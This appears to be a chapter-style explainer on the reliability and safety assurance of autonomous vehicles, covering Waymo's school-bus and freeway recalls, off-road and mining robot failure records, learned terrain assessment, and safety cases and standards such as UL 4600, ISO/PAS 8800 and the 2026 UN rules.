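In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA even after fixing it. Waymo therefore recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 over collisions with chains and gates, more than four months after all of them had received the repair, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. A software recall does not necessarily take vehicles off the road, so its date does not reliably show when a danger began or ended.

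### How an update made robotaxis pass school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's software is also designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that these two requirements came into conflict after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. When a robotaxi had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus, and the robotaxi drove on while children might still be crossing.

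Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in these cases identified the cause. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of 12 police citations, but no collisions.

Engineers call it a regression when something that used to work fails after a change elsewhere. The feature that kept robotaxis from blocking buses existed before August. The new prediction method may even have been more accurate overall, so testing either part by itself could have missed the problem.

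Regression testing means running each new version through scenarios that earlier versions handled correctly. The tests have to cover the complete software and last long enough. A school-bus test that ended when the car stopped would have missed this fault, because the car's mistake was to set off again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a similar failure on 8 May 2026, when a robotaxi stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, moved off and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its fleet in early November and filed a recall, 26E087, later that month.

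Engineers also need to test a repair on scenes they did not use to make it. A network retrained on recordings of ten failures may handle those ten correctly only because it has learned those recordings. Engineers should vary the position of the bus, the traffic and the lighting. They should also check for the opposite error, since a car that never moves for a bus could block one that needs to get out.

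Releasing an update in stages limits the harm from a regression that testing missed, but a small first stage may not reveal the regression. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 500 encounters with a stopped school bus. If 5% of the fleet receives the update first and meets 100 such buses, the fault has only an 18% chance of appearing. The whole fleet would meet 2,000 in the same time and would fail four times on average.

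### Whether the school-bus repair worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

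The fix did not end the violations, but without the total and the dates, the fact that most incidents came after it does not show whether they became more or less frequent. If NHTSA counted 25 incidents, ten in the two months before the fix and 15 in nine school months after it, then 60% came after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by two-thirds. If the count covered only a few months after the fix, the rate may have risen instead.

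The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it, and few school buses run in summer. Judging by the reply, citations also continued for up to four months after the fix.

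Some of the later incidents may have had other causes. In January 2026, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a remote agent wrongly told a robotaxi it could pass a bus. Changing the software's priorities might not have prevented that mistake. NHTSA is examining both the causes of the later incidents and the adequacy of the fix, and has not yet reached a finding.

### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

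In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed six events in Phoenix in which its vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. One happened on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its fleet got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

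On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 of its driving systems capable of driverless freeway operation. In the version of the filing that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements only in general terms. It gave details on 2 July. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the vehicle when it might be in one. Waymo had also improved its procedures for planned closures and given remote staff more ways to help a vehicle that entered one.

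Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June and "began to resume" freeway operations on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the return only "in the summer". A report that dates it to July could also be correct, because "began to resume" implies a gradual return and Waymo did not give NHTSA the June date until 2 July.

The problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's vehicles were involved in eight closed-lane incidents. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the second recall filing, 26E086, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more robotaxis entered lanes that a construction crew had closed with cones.

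On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all of the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, which posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV also cited a robotaxi that tried to pass highway patrol cars while they were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Until then, Waymo can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

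Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

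Waymo reported 13 entries over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. The totals are similar, but the June repair may still have helped, because Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September and the second recall includes sixth-generation vehicles, which the first did not. Nobody outside the company knows how many closed lanes its vehicles passed correctly in either period.

The gap between the two periods may be more informative. The 13 spring entries fell on only three days. At that pace, there would have been about eight such days between 25 June and 1 October. If there were none, the repair probably helped at first, and a later release, a new type of vehicle or a different style of closure may have brought the problem back. If there were such days but the second recall does not cover them, the repair may never have worked well.

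### How many encounters a repair needs

Suppose that, before a repair, a fleet's vehicles entered one in every 1,000 closed freeway lanes they encountered. If the repair changed nothing, their chance of passing the next n closures correctly would be

0.999ⁿ,

which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. So 3,000 encounters without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the new rate is lower than the old one. This is the same zero-failure bound that applies to deaths per mile, but a developer can collect the evidence much faster by counting only relevant encounters.

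Waymo's vehicles pass through more than 10,000 construction zones a day on all types of road, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. If 100 of those each day involved a closed freeway lane, the fleet would take a month to encounter 3,000 such zones.

Even a month without a failure would not show that the failure rate was below one in 10,000. That would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure, or ten months. The calculation also treats the old rate as known, but a developer usually has to estimate it from a few failures.

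The encounters must also be independent, and Waymo's events show that they may not be. Seven robotaxis failed in the Bay Area on one day and five in Phoenix on another. Human drivers differ in how they read a confusing row of cones, but vehicles with the same software are likely to misread it in the same way. If 30 robotaxis each pass the same 100 closures, the resulting 3,000 encounters are much weaker evidence than one pass through each of 3,000 different closures.

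### Floodwater and the limits of restricting operation

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 systems, Waymo said it had restricted operation the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from fast roads that might flood. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

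Later in May, flash floods in Atlanta caught several Waymo vehicles, and the company paused its service there. A restriction of this kind works only if the developer can predict where the water will be, so the car's ability to stop for water matters most when that prediction fails.

### What the filings leave unknown

Waymo's filings on the school buses, the first freeway recall and the floodwater show what the vehicles did, how many systems were affected and when Waymo changed them. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in all three, although descriptions elsewhere in the filings contain some clues.

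| Event | What Waymo reported | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | New predictions led vehicles to conclude that they were blocking the bus | Whether the predictions were wrong, or correct but badly used |
| Phoenix closures, April | Vehicles did not recognise ramp-closure signs | Whether the detector missed the signs or later software misread them, and whether the map should have contained the closures |
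| Bay Area closures, May | Vehicles gave other hazards too much priority "and/or" failed to recognise the zone | Which explanation applies to which vehicle |
| Floodwater, April | The vehicle detected the water and slowed | Whether a network or a rule decided that slowing was enough |

The second freeway recall is no clearer. Wilkins quotes a description of vehicles "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which could cover both perception and planning. He attributes the phrase to the California DMV, but his link leads to the recall filing. Three robotaxis that the DMV cited near Burlingame may not be the three from 9 November, because SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates the construction-zone entry to 5 November.

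How a failure was fixed is weak evidence of what caused it. For example, a map of planned closures can keep a car out of a closed lane whether its detector, its planner or a written rule would have failed there.

Outsiders need to know the cause of a failure to judge how far its repair will generalise. If a written rule ranked construction zones below other hazards, engineers can correct the ranking and check everywhere the code uses it. But if a network failed to recognise widely spaced cones, retraining may fix the recorded cases and still leave it unable to recognise fallen cones.

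### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

How many earlier test results remain valid after an update depends on what changed. A developer that discarded them all every time would never accumulate enough evidence, but keeping them all could cause it to overlook a regression. If engineers change only the map, earlier tests of the detector remain valid because its weights are the same, although the complete vehicle may behave differently. If they retrain the detector, they need to repeat those tests.

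Engineers can also run the old and new versions on the same recordings. If the two make different decisions in 200 of 100,000 recorded encounters, engineers can review all 200 and simulate what would have happened next. Agreement in the rest is a good reason to carry over the earlier results for those kinds of scene, but it provides no evidence about scenes that are not in the recordings.

Conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier for failure-free miles, can estimate how much the old version's record reduces the testing an update needs. Suppose an assessor accepts, from the old version's long record, that its failure rate is one in 100,000 encounters. Before testing the update, she is 90% confident that it has not raised this rate, and assumes that otherwise the new rate is just above one in 1,000. She then needs about 750 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident that the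 new rate is no higher than one in 1,000. If she starts out only 50% confident that the update did no harm, she needs about 2,970, almost as many as she would need without the old record.

Justifying the 90% is the hard part. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and an assessor could reasonably have assumed that the software's record of waiting for school buses still applied.

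## Reliability off public roads

Robotaxi developers can assume that the road will bear the car's weight, but a vehicle crossing a muddy field or a forest has to detect where it can drive. A slipping tyre or a lost radio link may also stop it before its software makes a mistake. Some off-road operators, such as mines, have an advantage over robotaxi companies because they can ban pedestrians from their roads.

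### How the required function changes

| Vehicle | Typical task | Main difficulties | People nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining haul truck | Follow a mapped road between digger and dump | Dust, fallen rocks, wet clay | Few, trained, mostly in vehicles |
| Farm machine | Follow crop rows without crushing plants | Leaves that hide the row and weaken satellite signals | Few |
| Yard truck | Move trailers between parking bays and loading docks | Tight reversing, buildings that block satellite signals | Some workers on foot |
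| Delivery robot | Travel along pavements and cross streets | Kerbs, gaps in mobile coverage | Many, including children |
| Military carrier | Carry supplies across country | No road, jammed radio and satellite signals | Varies |

The same fault can require different responses from different vehicles. A haul truck that loses its radio link can stop and wait for staff. A military carrier that stops in open country may be lost, so its required function may include driving on or returning by itself.

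Losing satellite positioning matters more in a maize field than on open grassland. A machine that estimates its position from its wheel turns, with an error of 1% of the distance travelled, is 50 metres out after 5 kilometres. That may be tolerable on grassland. In maize rows 75 centimetres apart, a sideways error of 1% would put the machine on top of the plants after about 40 metres, so it has to find the rows with a camera or lidar.

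### Early field studies of ground robots

Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, followed 13 robots of seven models for two years. The robots averaged 8 hours between failures and were available less than half the time. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, extended the record to 15 robots and three years. The mean time between failures rose to 24 hours and availability to 54%. If both figures measure time in the same way, a failure put a robot out of action for about 20 hours on average.

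If failures occurred at a constant rate, a robot with a mean time between failures of 24 hours would have a 72% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without one. But Carlson and colleagues warn that the times between failures varied too widely for the means to predict future failures reliably.

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 robot models used in military work or urban search and rescue, including the response at the World Trade Center. The mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours. The paper classified failures by cause (physical or human), effect on the task, and whether the crew could repair them in the field. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) found that human slips, such as pressing the wrong button, were more common than mistakes in deciding what to do.

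The most common physical cause of failure varied between studies. In the 2003 sample, the platform caused 42% of field robots' failures and the control system 29%. A year later, the control system was the most common cause, at 32%. In one of the studies that Carlson and Murphy combined in 2005, half of the failures came from effectors, the parts that move the robot or its tools.

Common problems also included short radio range and too little bandwidth for the video that operators relied on. The figures therefore mainly describe machinery, controls and radio links, and provide little evidence about learned software. They are still relevant to it because the failure rates of the platform and its software add up. If the platform fails once in 24 hours and the software once in 1,000, the robot fails about every 23.4 hours, and perfect software would extend that interval by only about 34 minutes.

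### What later records measure

Comparable figures remained scarce. *Results of the Survey* (2017), which asked people working in robotics about failures, notes that actual failure rates are "rarely available". Some respondents included idle time, although they were asked for operating time. A robot that works two hours a day and fails every fifth day has a mean time between failures of 10 operating hours, or 120 hours if idle time is counted.

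The largest later record comes from an iron-rich but data-poor industry, mining.

In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) analysed 998 safety incidents at a single site in Western Australia. Driverless haul trucks had 866 incidents per million hours, and trucks with drivers had 968. If the rates rest on those 998 incidents, a difference this small could be due to chance, however the incidents were split between the two kinds of truck. The most common hazard for driverless trucks was the condition of the haul road, including objects on it, whether or not the truck had identified them. Because that category mixes perception errors with bad roads, the incident rate reflects the whole mining operation.

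In *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), a robot needed eight interventions on a long run. Five came from tyres slipping on wet ground, and two from small trees that were outside the camera's view and hidden from the lidar by the robot's own pillars. The planner caused only one, by smoothing out two tight turns between trees, though software that recognised slippery ground might have prevented some of the slips.

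Farm trials measure guidance more directly. The camera-guided robot in *A Vision-Based Navigation System for Arable Fields* (2023) left its crop row completely four times in 4.5 kilometres, and the published accuracy figures exclude those four failures. *LeCropFollow* (2026) reports an average of 4.8 collisions per run in harvested maize. In its flowering-stage trials, every method did noticeably worse than its developers had reported. The paper attributes this drop, an example of distribution shift within a single crop, to rough ground and dense leaves.

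### How a machine learns where it can drive

Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, describe a typical system for learned terrain assessment. Their software divides the 100 by 100 metres around an all-terrain vehicle into cells 40 centimetres wide. Lidar supplies heights and slopes, and general-purpose image networks add features that help to tell grass from rock. Another network then predicts a cost and a maximum speed for each cell. The planner looks for the path with the lowest

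total = Σ C(x) + K·d,

where C(x) is the cost at each point x on the path, d is the distance left to the goal at its end, and K sets how much a detour is worth. It rules out paths that exceed the speed limit of any cell.

The network learns from about four hours of expert driving, without hand-labeled terrain. Training adjusts the costs until the planner's paths resemble the expert's. The network also learns to fill gaps in the map by predicting what the sensors later recorded from closer up.

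The network predicts a range of possible traversal costs for each cell. Suppose a dark patch has an 80% chance of a cost of 1 and a 20% chance of a cost of 10, while a rough track has a certain cost of 4. The patch has the lower average cost, 2.8, but a cautious planner that uses only the worst 20% of outcomes compares 10 with 4 and takes the track.

In *FLINT*, Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026) use a single camera and treat ground that a vehicle has crossed as passable. They point out that such labels depend on the vehicle. Labels from a vehicle that can crush a bush will train the network to treat bushes as passable, which is wrong for a smaller robot. Their system has this weakness, because they trained it on recordings from an all-terrain vehicle and ran it on a much smaller Husky robot. One of the serious errors in their trial sent the robot into high grass. The change of vehicle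 may have contributed, but the trial did not test this.

### Grass, water and slopes

Tall grass can look like a wall in lidar data. A vehicle whose software relies on shape alone will not enter it, while one whose software has been trained to treat grass as passable may drive onto a rock hidden inside. Still water can reflect laser pulses away from the sensor, which leaves a hole in the map, and the camera image may show only reflected sky. Neither sensor reliably shows whether the water is 5 centimetres deep or 2 metres.

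The depth of a ditch is hard to judge from a distance. If a lidar is 1.8 metres above the ground and a ditch 1 metre wide begins 20 metres ahead, the lowest pulse that clears the near edge hits the far wall only 9 centimetres below the rim. A shallow ditch and a deep one look the same until the vehicle gets closer.

A slope can be passable at one speed and dangerous at another. At 8 m/s on level ground, a rigid vehicle with wheels 1.5 metres apart and a centre of gravity 0.7 metres high would tip in a bend tighter than about 6 metres in radius, if its tyres did not slide first. Turning uphill on a 20° side slope at the same speed, it would tip at a radius of about 10 metres. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) tested steering software for rollovers and collisions on hilly trails in Michigan at fixed speeds from 4 to 10 m/s, and used simulation for speeds that would have been unsafe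 in the real vehicle.

### A field trial in snow

Triest and colleagues tested four versions of their software on a full-size all-terrain vehicle, over a course of about 1.4 kilometres with snow, vegetation and man-made obstacles. A safety operator took over if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress.

| Version | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
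| Fills map gaps, learned cost | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Fills map gaps, hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Does not fill map gaps | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |
| Fills map gaps, learned cost, cautious planner | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |

Traffic cones had not appeared in the training data. The first version planned a path straight through them, while the cautious planner penalized them heavily enough to drive around them.

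Interventions fell from four to one, or 75%. The abstract claims "80% fewer navigation errors", which seems to count one collision twice. The drop is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, five interventions would split at least this unevenly about 38% of the time. Even the cautious version needed one intervention on a difficult course that takes about five minutes at 4.49 m/s.

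Bonilla and colleagues covered more ground, 4.47 kilometres over four runs on one route, but at only about 0.6 m/s. Each run needed three to eight interventions. The researchers distinguished misjudged terrain from cases where the planner could not see round a sharp turn, but their totals combine the two. Their best run was 99% autonomous and still needed three interventions in 1.1 kilometres. A high percentage is easy to reach when each intervention is short, and in *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), most interventions took less than 20 seconds or 5 metres.

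Even a drive of several kilometres without intervention would be weak evidence of reliability. The vehicle in *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) drove 5.5 kilometres continuously at an average of 27 km/h. If nobody intervened, the zero-failure bound on the intervention rate is one per 1.8 kilometres with 95% confidence, and it applies only to similar terrain.

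### The fenced mine

Mine operators can remove many of these problems instead of relying on software to solve them. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) advises them to separate driverless trucks from manned vehicles where possible, give other workers alternative access, stop work in bad weather, and use systems that fail to a safe state.

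These controls can also fail. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision between a driverless truck and a manned water cart, whose driver had minor injuries. The control room had sent the truck round a turning loop that was in the control system but not signed or marked on the ground, and the water-cart driver did not know that the truck would turn. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. If it began braking after one second and slowed at 2 m/s², it would have needed 42 metres to stop. WorkSafe WA blames poor procedures for changing the mine's roads, a problem that a better detector would not have corrected.

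Bad weather can also reach a site before operators stop work. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, an unloaded driverless truck lost traction in a fast-moving weather system and slid into the path of a loaded one, according to Fully Loaded's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*.

A stopped autonomous truck is not always safe to approach. AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* reports that two trucks stopped as designed when a communications trailer failed. When two operators tried to board them, the trucks unexpectedly drove forward.

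In open country there may be no control room, marked road or restricted access, so the vehicle depends much more on its own perception. A good safety record from a mine is therefore weak evidence that a forestry or military vehicle will be safe, even if the vehicles use the same neural network.

### Missing failure data

Mining companies publish distances and tonnages far more readily than failures. Komatsu introduced commercial driverless haulage in 2008 and has commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*. Yet *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020) describes itself as the first evaluation of such incidents at a mine.

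EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) claims 120 million kilometres across more than 2,500 trucks. Truck News' *Volvo, Boliden move 700,000 tonnes autonomously at Swedish mine* reports 56,000 kilometres. Neither gives the number of failures, collisions or interventions. If EACON's trucks had one serious incident per million kilometres, its record would contain about 120 incidents, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 9% of its value. None of the mining or field records above separately reports how often learned perception fails in ordinary work.

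### What the machine standards require

ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), sets safety requirements for autonomous machines and for the systems and infrastructure around them, including hardware and software. This broad scope suits mining, where a communications trailer or an unmarked road can be a hazard. BSI, the British standards body, says it does not cover remote control or automated features that perform a single function.

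The current edition of ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023), covers driverless trucks in places such as warehouses. Their control systems must safely manage speed, steering, stability and load, and according to TÜV Rheinland (2021), some of these functions depend on the brakes and on detecting people. The standard assigns each safety function a performance level from a to e, based on the hazards that function addresses. Level d corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. According to Fabrico, a software vendor, a truck may move no faster than 0.3 m/s while its detection of people is switched off, for example when docking.

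A warehouse truck can use a laser scanner that stops it for any object above a certain size. The manufacturer can test the scanner with standard objects and calculate how often its electronics will fail dangerously. This approach works well on a clear floor, and ISO (2023) specifies how to prepare the operating zone because its condition strongly affects safety. The standard's 2020 edition, as listed by ANSI, gave no requirements for the additional hazards of extreme climates or of public areas, such as the pavements where delivery robots operate.

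In tall grass, the same scanner would stop a farm machine constantly. To keep moving, the machine has to distinguish grass from a worker crouching in it, which probably requires a learned detector. The performance level is then a poor measure of the main danger. Suppose the detector's electronics meet level d, but the network misses one crouching worker in 100. If the machine encounters one such worker every 100 hours, it misses one every 10,000 hours, a rate 100 times the limit for level d. Its operator could reduce the danger more reliably by mowing the route or keeping people out of the field.

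## Safety cases, standards and permission to operate

A robotaxi company has to show that its vehicles are safe among pedestrians, because it cannot keep people away from them as a mine operator can with driverless trucks. Road mileage accumulates too slowly to demonstrate safety by itself, and mathematical proofs cover only part of the vehicle. Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

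### A safety case for one claim

A hypothetical robotaxi operates on mapped city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and light rain. Its developer claims that it detects pedestrians and yields to them. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the developer divides it into six smaller ones.

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Detecting every pedestrian within 35 metres leaves enough room to stop | Wet-road brake tests, with a stopping distance of 29 metres from 50 km/h |
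| Data | The images cover the people and conditions in the operational design domain | Counts of children, wheelchair users and others by light and weather; a second check of sample labels |
| Model performance | The detector dangerously misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 | 30,000 independent encounters on streets not used in training, with no dangerous miss |
| Monitoring | A separate lidar check stops the vehicle for at least 99% of the pedestrians the detector misses | 300 track runs with the detector's output hidden, all successful |
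| Integration | The complete vehicle starts braking within 0.7 seconds | Timing on the vehicle's own computer under full load |
| Operation | The vehicle stays within its domain, and engineers retest every update | Fleet logs, update records and near-miss reports |

The claims depend on each other. The 29-metre stopping distance consists of 9.7 metres travelled during the 0.7-second delay and 19.3 metres of braking at 5 m/s². If the delay were 1.2 seconds, the vehicle would need 36 metres to stop, and detecting pedestrians at 35 metres would no longer be enough.

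The developer then multiplies the two miss rates. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the lidar check misses one in 100 of those, the vehicle fails to yield once in a million encounters.

A reviewer asks about people lying in the road. Suppose they account for one encounter in 50,000. There is then a 55% chance that the 30,000 test encounters included none. The lidar check ignores anything under 40 centimetres high so that the vehicle does not brake for litter. If both channels miss everyone lying down, the vehicle fails to yield in at least one encounter in 50,000, which is 20 times the claimed rate, even though all the evidence in the table is true.

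Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. Salako and Muhammad cite Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety arguments that requires developers to address defeaters explicitly. Here the developer could lower the height limit to 20 centimetres and run 300 track tests with a mannequin lying in the road. If the vehicle stopped every time, the developer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such people, which amounts to at most one miss in 5 million encounters overall. Engineers would also have to check how often the lower limit makes the vehicle brake for litter. Excluding people lying in the road from the operational design domain would not help, because the vehicle cannot predict where they will be.

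Even at one failure per million encounters, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each meet 20 pedestrians a day would fail to yield about seven times a year. Some of those pedestrians would get out of the way in time. The safety case can support an estimate of the failure rate, but someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

### ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and AMLAS

Three documents help developers build such arguments, but all leave that decision open. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. It includes a model of how causes lead to wrong outputs, which developers use to derive safety requirements for the network.

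The largest practical addition in ISO/PAS 8800 may be a separate life cycle for the dataset, covering safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. A developer who analysed the robotaxi's dataset this way would have a good chance of noticing that it contained no examples of people lying down.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the choice of architecture, the use of virtual and physical tests, and the structure of the assurance argument. Developers must plan to re-evaluate that argument periodically after deployment, and the guidance covers retraining, revalidation and reapproval. One annex deals with identifying software units inside a neural network, the difficulty that Salay and colleagues raised in 2017.

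ISO explains that the document sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because applications vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. A developer who chooses "one in 10,000" therefore has to justify that number. The document also leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. It covers only series-production road vehicles, which excludes mining trucks and pavement robots. ISO has marked this first edition for revision.

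UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2020) covers the whole vehicle and requires a safety case. Its long lists of prompts were written mainly for light road vehicles, but many also apply to other ground vehicles. The third edition, which appears to be the latest, added driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The prompts make it harder to forget a topic, but developers and assessors still have to judge whether each answer is good enough.

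Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, concentrates on the learned component. Developers work through six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for part of the safety argument. For the data stage, developers must argue that the dataset is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

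AMLAS would suit the detector in the robotaxi example, but it takes the vehicle-level safety requirements as given. If 35 metres is too short, a developer can complete all six stages correctly and still have an unsafe vehicle. The York researchers later published a companion method, SACE, for the whole autonomous system. In both methods, engineers decide how much evidence is enough.

### How safe is safe enough

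The easiest criterion to measure is whether a fleet has fewer serious crashes per mile than average drivers. But a fleet can meet this criterion while shifting risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people over some distance, 20 of them pedestrians. A robotaxi fleet that kills 80 people over the same distance, 40 of them pedestrians, is safer overall but twice as dangerous to pedestrians.

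Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard, requiring safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An assessor can apply this standard to a single event as well as to a crash rate. For example, a robotaxi that passes a school bus with flashing red lights falls short, however few crashes its fleet has, because a careful driver would have stopped. But someone has to define how a careful driver behaves, as Waymo had to when it chose a response time for its model driver.

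"No unreasonable risk" is the broadest criterion. It lets a regulator consider who bears the risk and what the company could have done to reduce it, but it sets no numerical threshold. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, and the law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the usual definitions of safety are too narrow for vehicles without drivers and should also cover legal and ethical constraints.

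The same fleet can meet one criterion and fail another. Suppose that in the robotaxi fleet's yearly encounters, average drivers would fail to yield 50 times and careful drivers three times. If the fleet fails seven times, it does much better than average drivers but worse than careful ones. Whether its risk is unreasonable depends on who is judging, and perhaps on how cheaply the developer could prevent the remaining failures.

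### When a company argues its own case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Waymo staff, describes how the company judges whether its system is ready for the road. Waymo aims for the absence of unreasonable risk and considers hazards from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. The paper outlines the approach but does not give the full requirements and test results for any particular release. Aurora has published a tree of claims for its driverless lorries, also without most of the evidence. Outsiders can examine the reasoning in both but cannot check whether a detector met its requirement.

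Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, raised a general objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and would probably find more hazards if asked to show that it is unsafe.

The best-known example is a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. He wanted engineers to keep producing safety cases, but to call them "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand.

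Supporters can reply that critics can at least challenge a written argument. In the robotaxi example, the reviewer found the defeater by comparing the detector's test data with the height limit of the lidar check. A developer who published only a crash rate would have hidden both. This is a good argument for written cases, but it assumes that the reviewer sees the details and has a reason to look for flaws.

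UL 4600 does not ensure either. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says that one kind of assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The developer does not have to reveal the technical content to the public or any third party. Such an assessor could therefore confirm that the robotaxi's case discusses people lying in the road and leave the developer to decide whether 300 mannequin tests are enough.

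The August 2025 release that caused Waymo's school-bus failures presumably passed the company's own review. An independent reviewer might have asked for evidence that the new prediction method did not affect stopping for buses, but nobody outside Waymo can tell whether its own reviewers did.

### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must monitor and report how they perform after deployment.

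The rules set no single numerical target. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) emphasises the January draft's reliance on a safety case. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts depended more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach suits learned software, because developers could train a network to pass a fixed set of tests, but it gives the authorities much more to judge.

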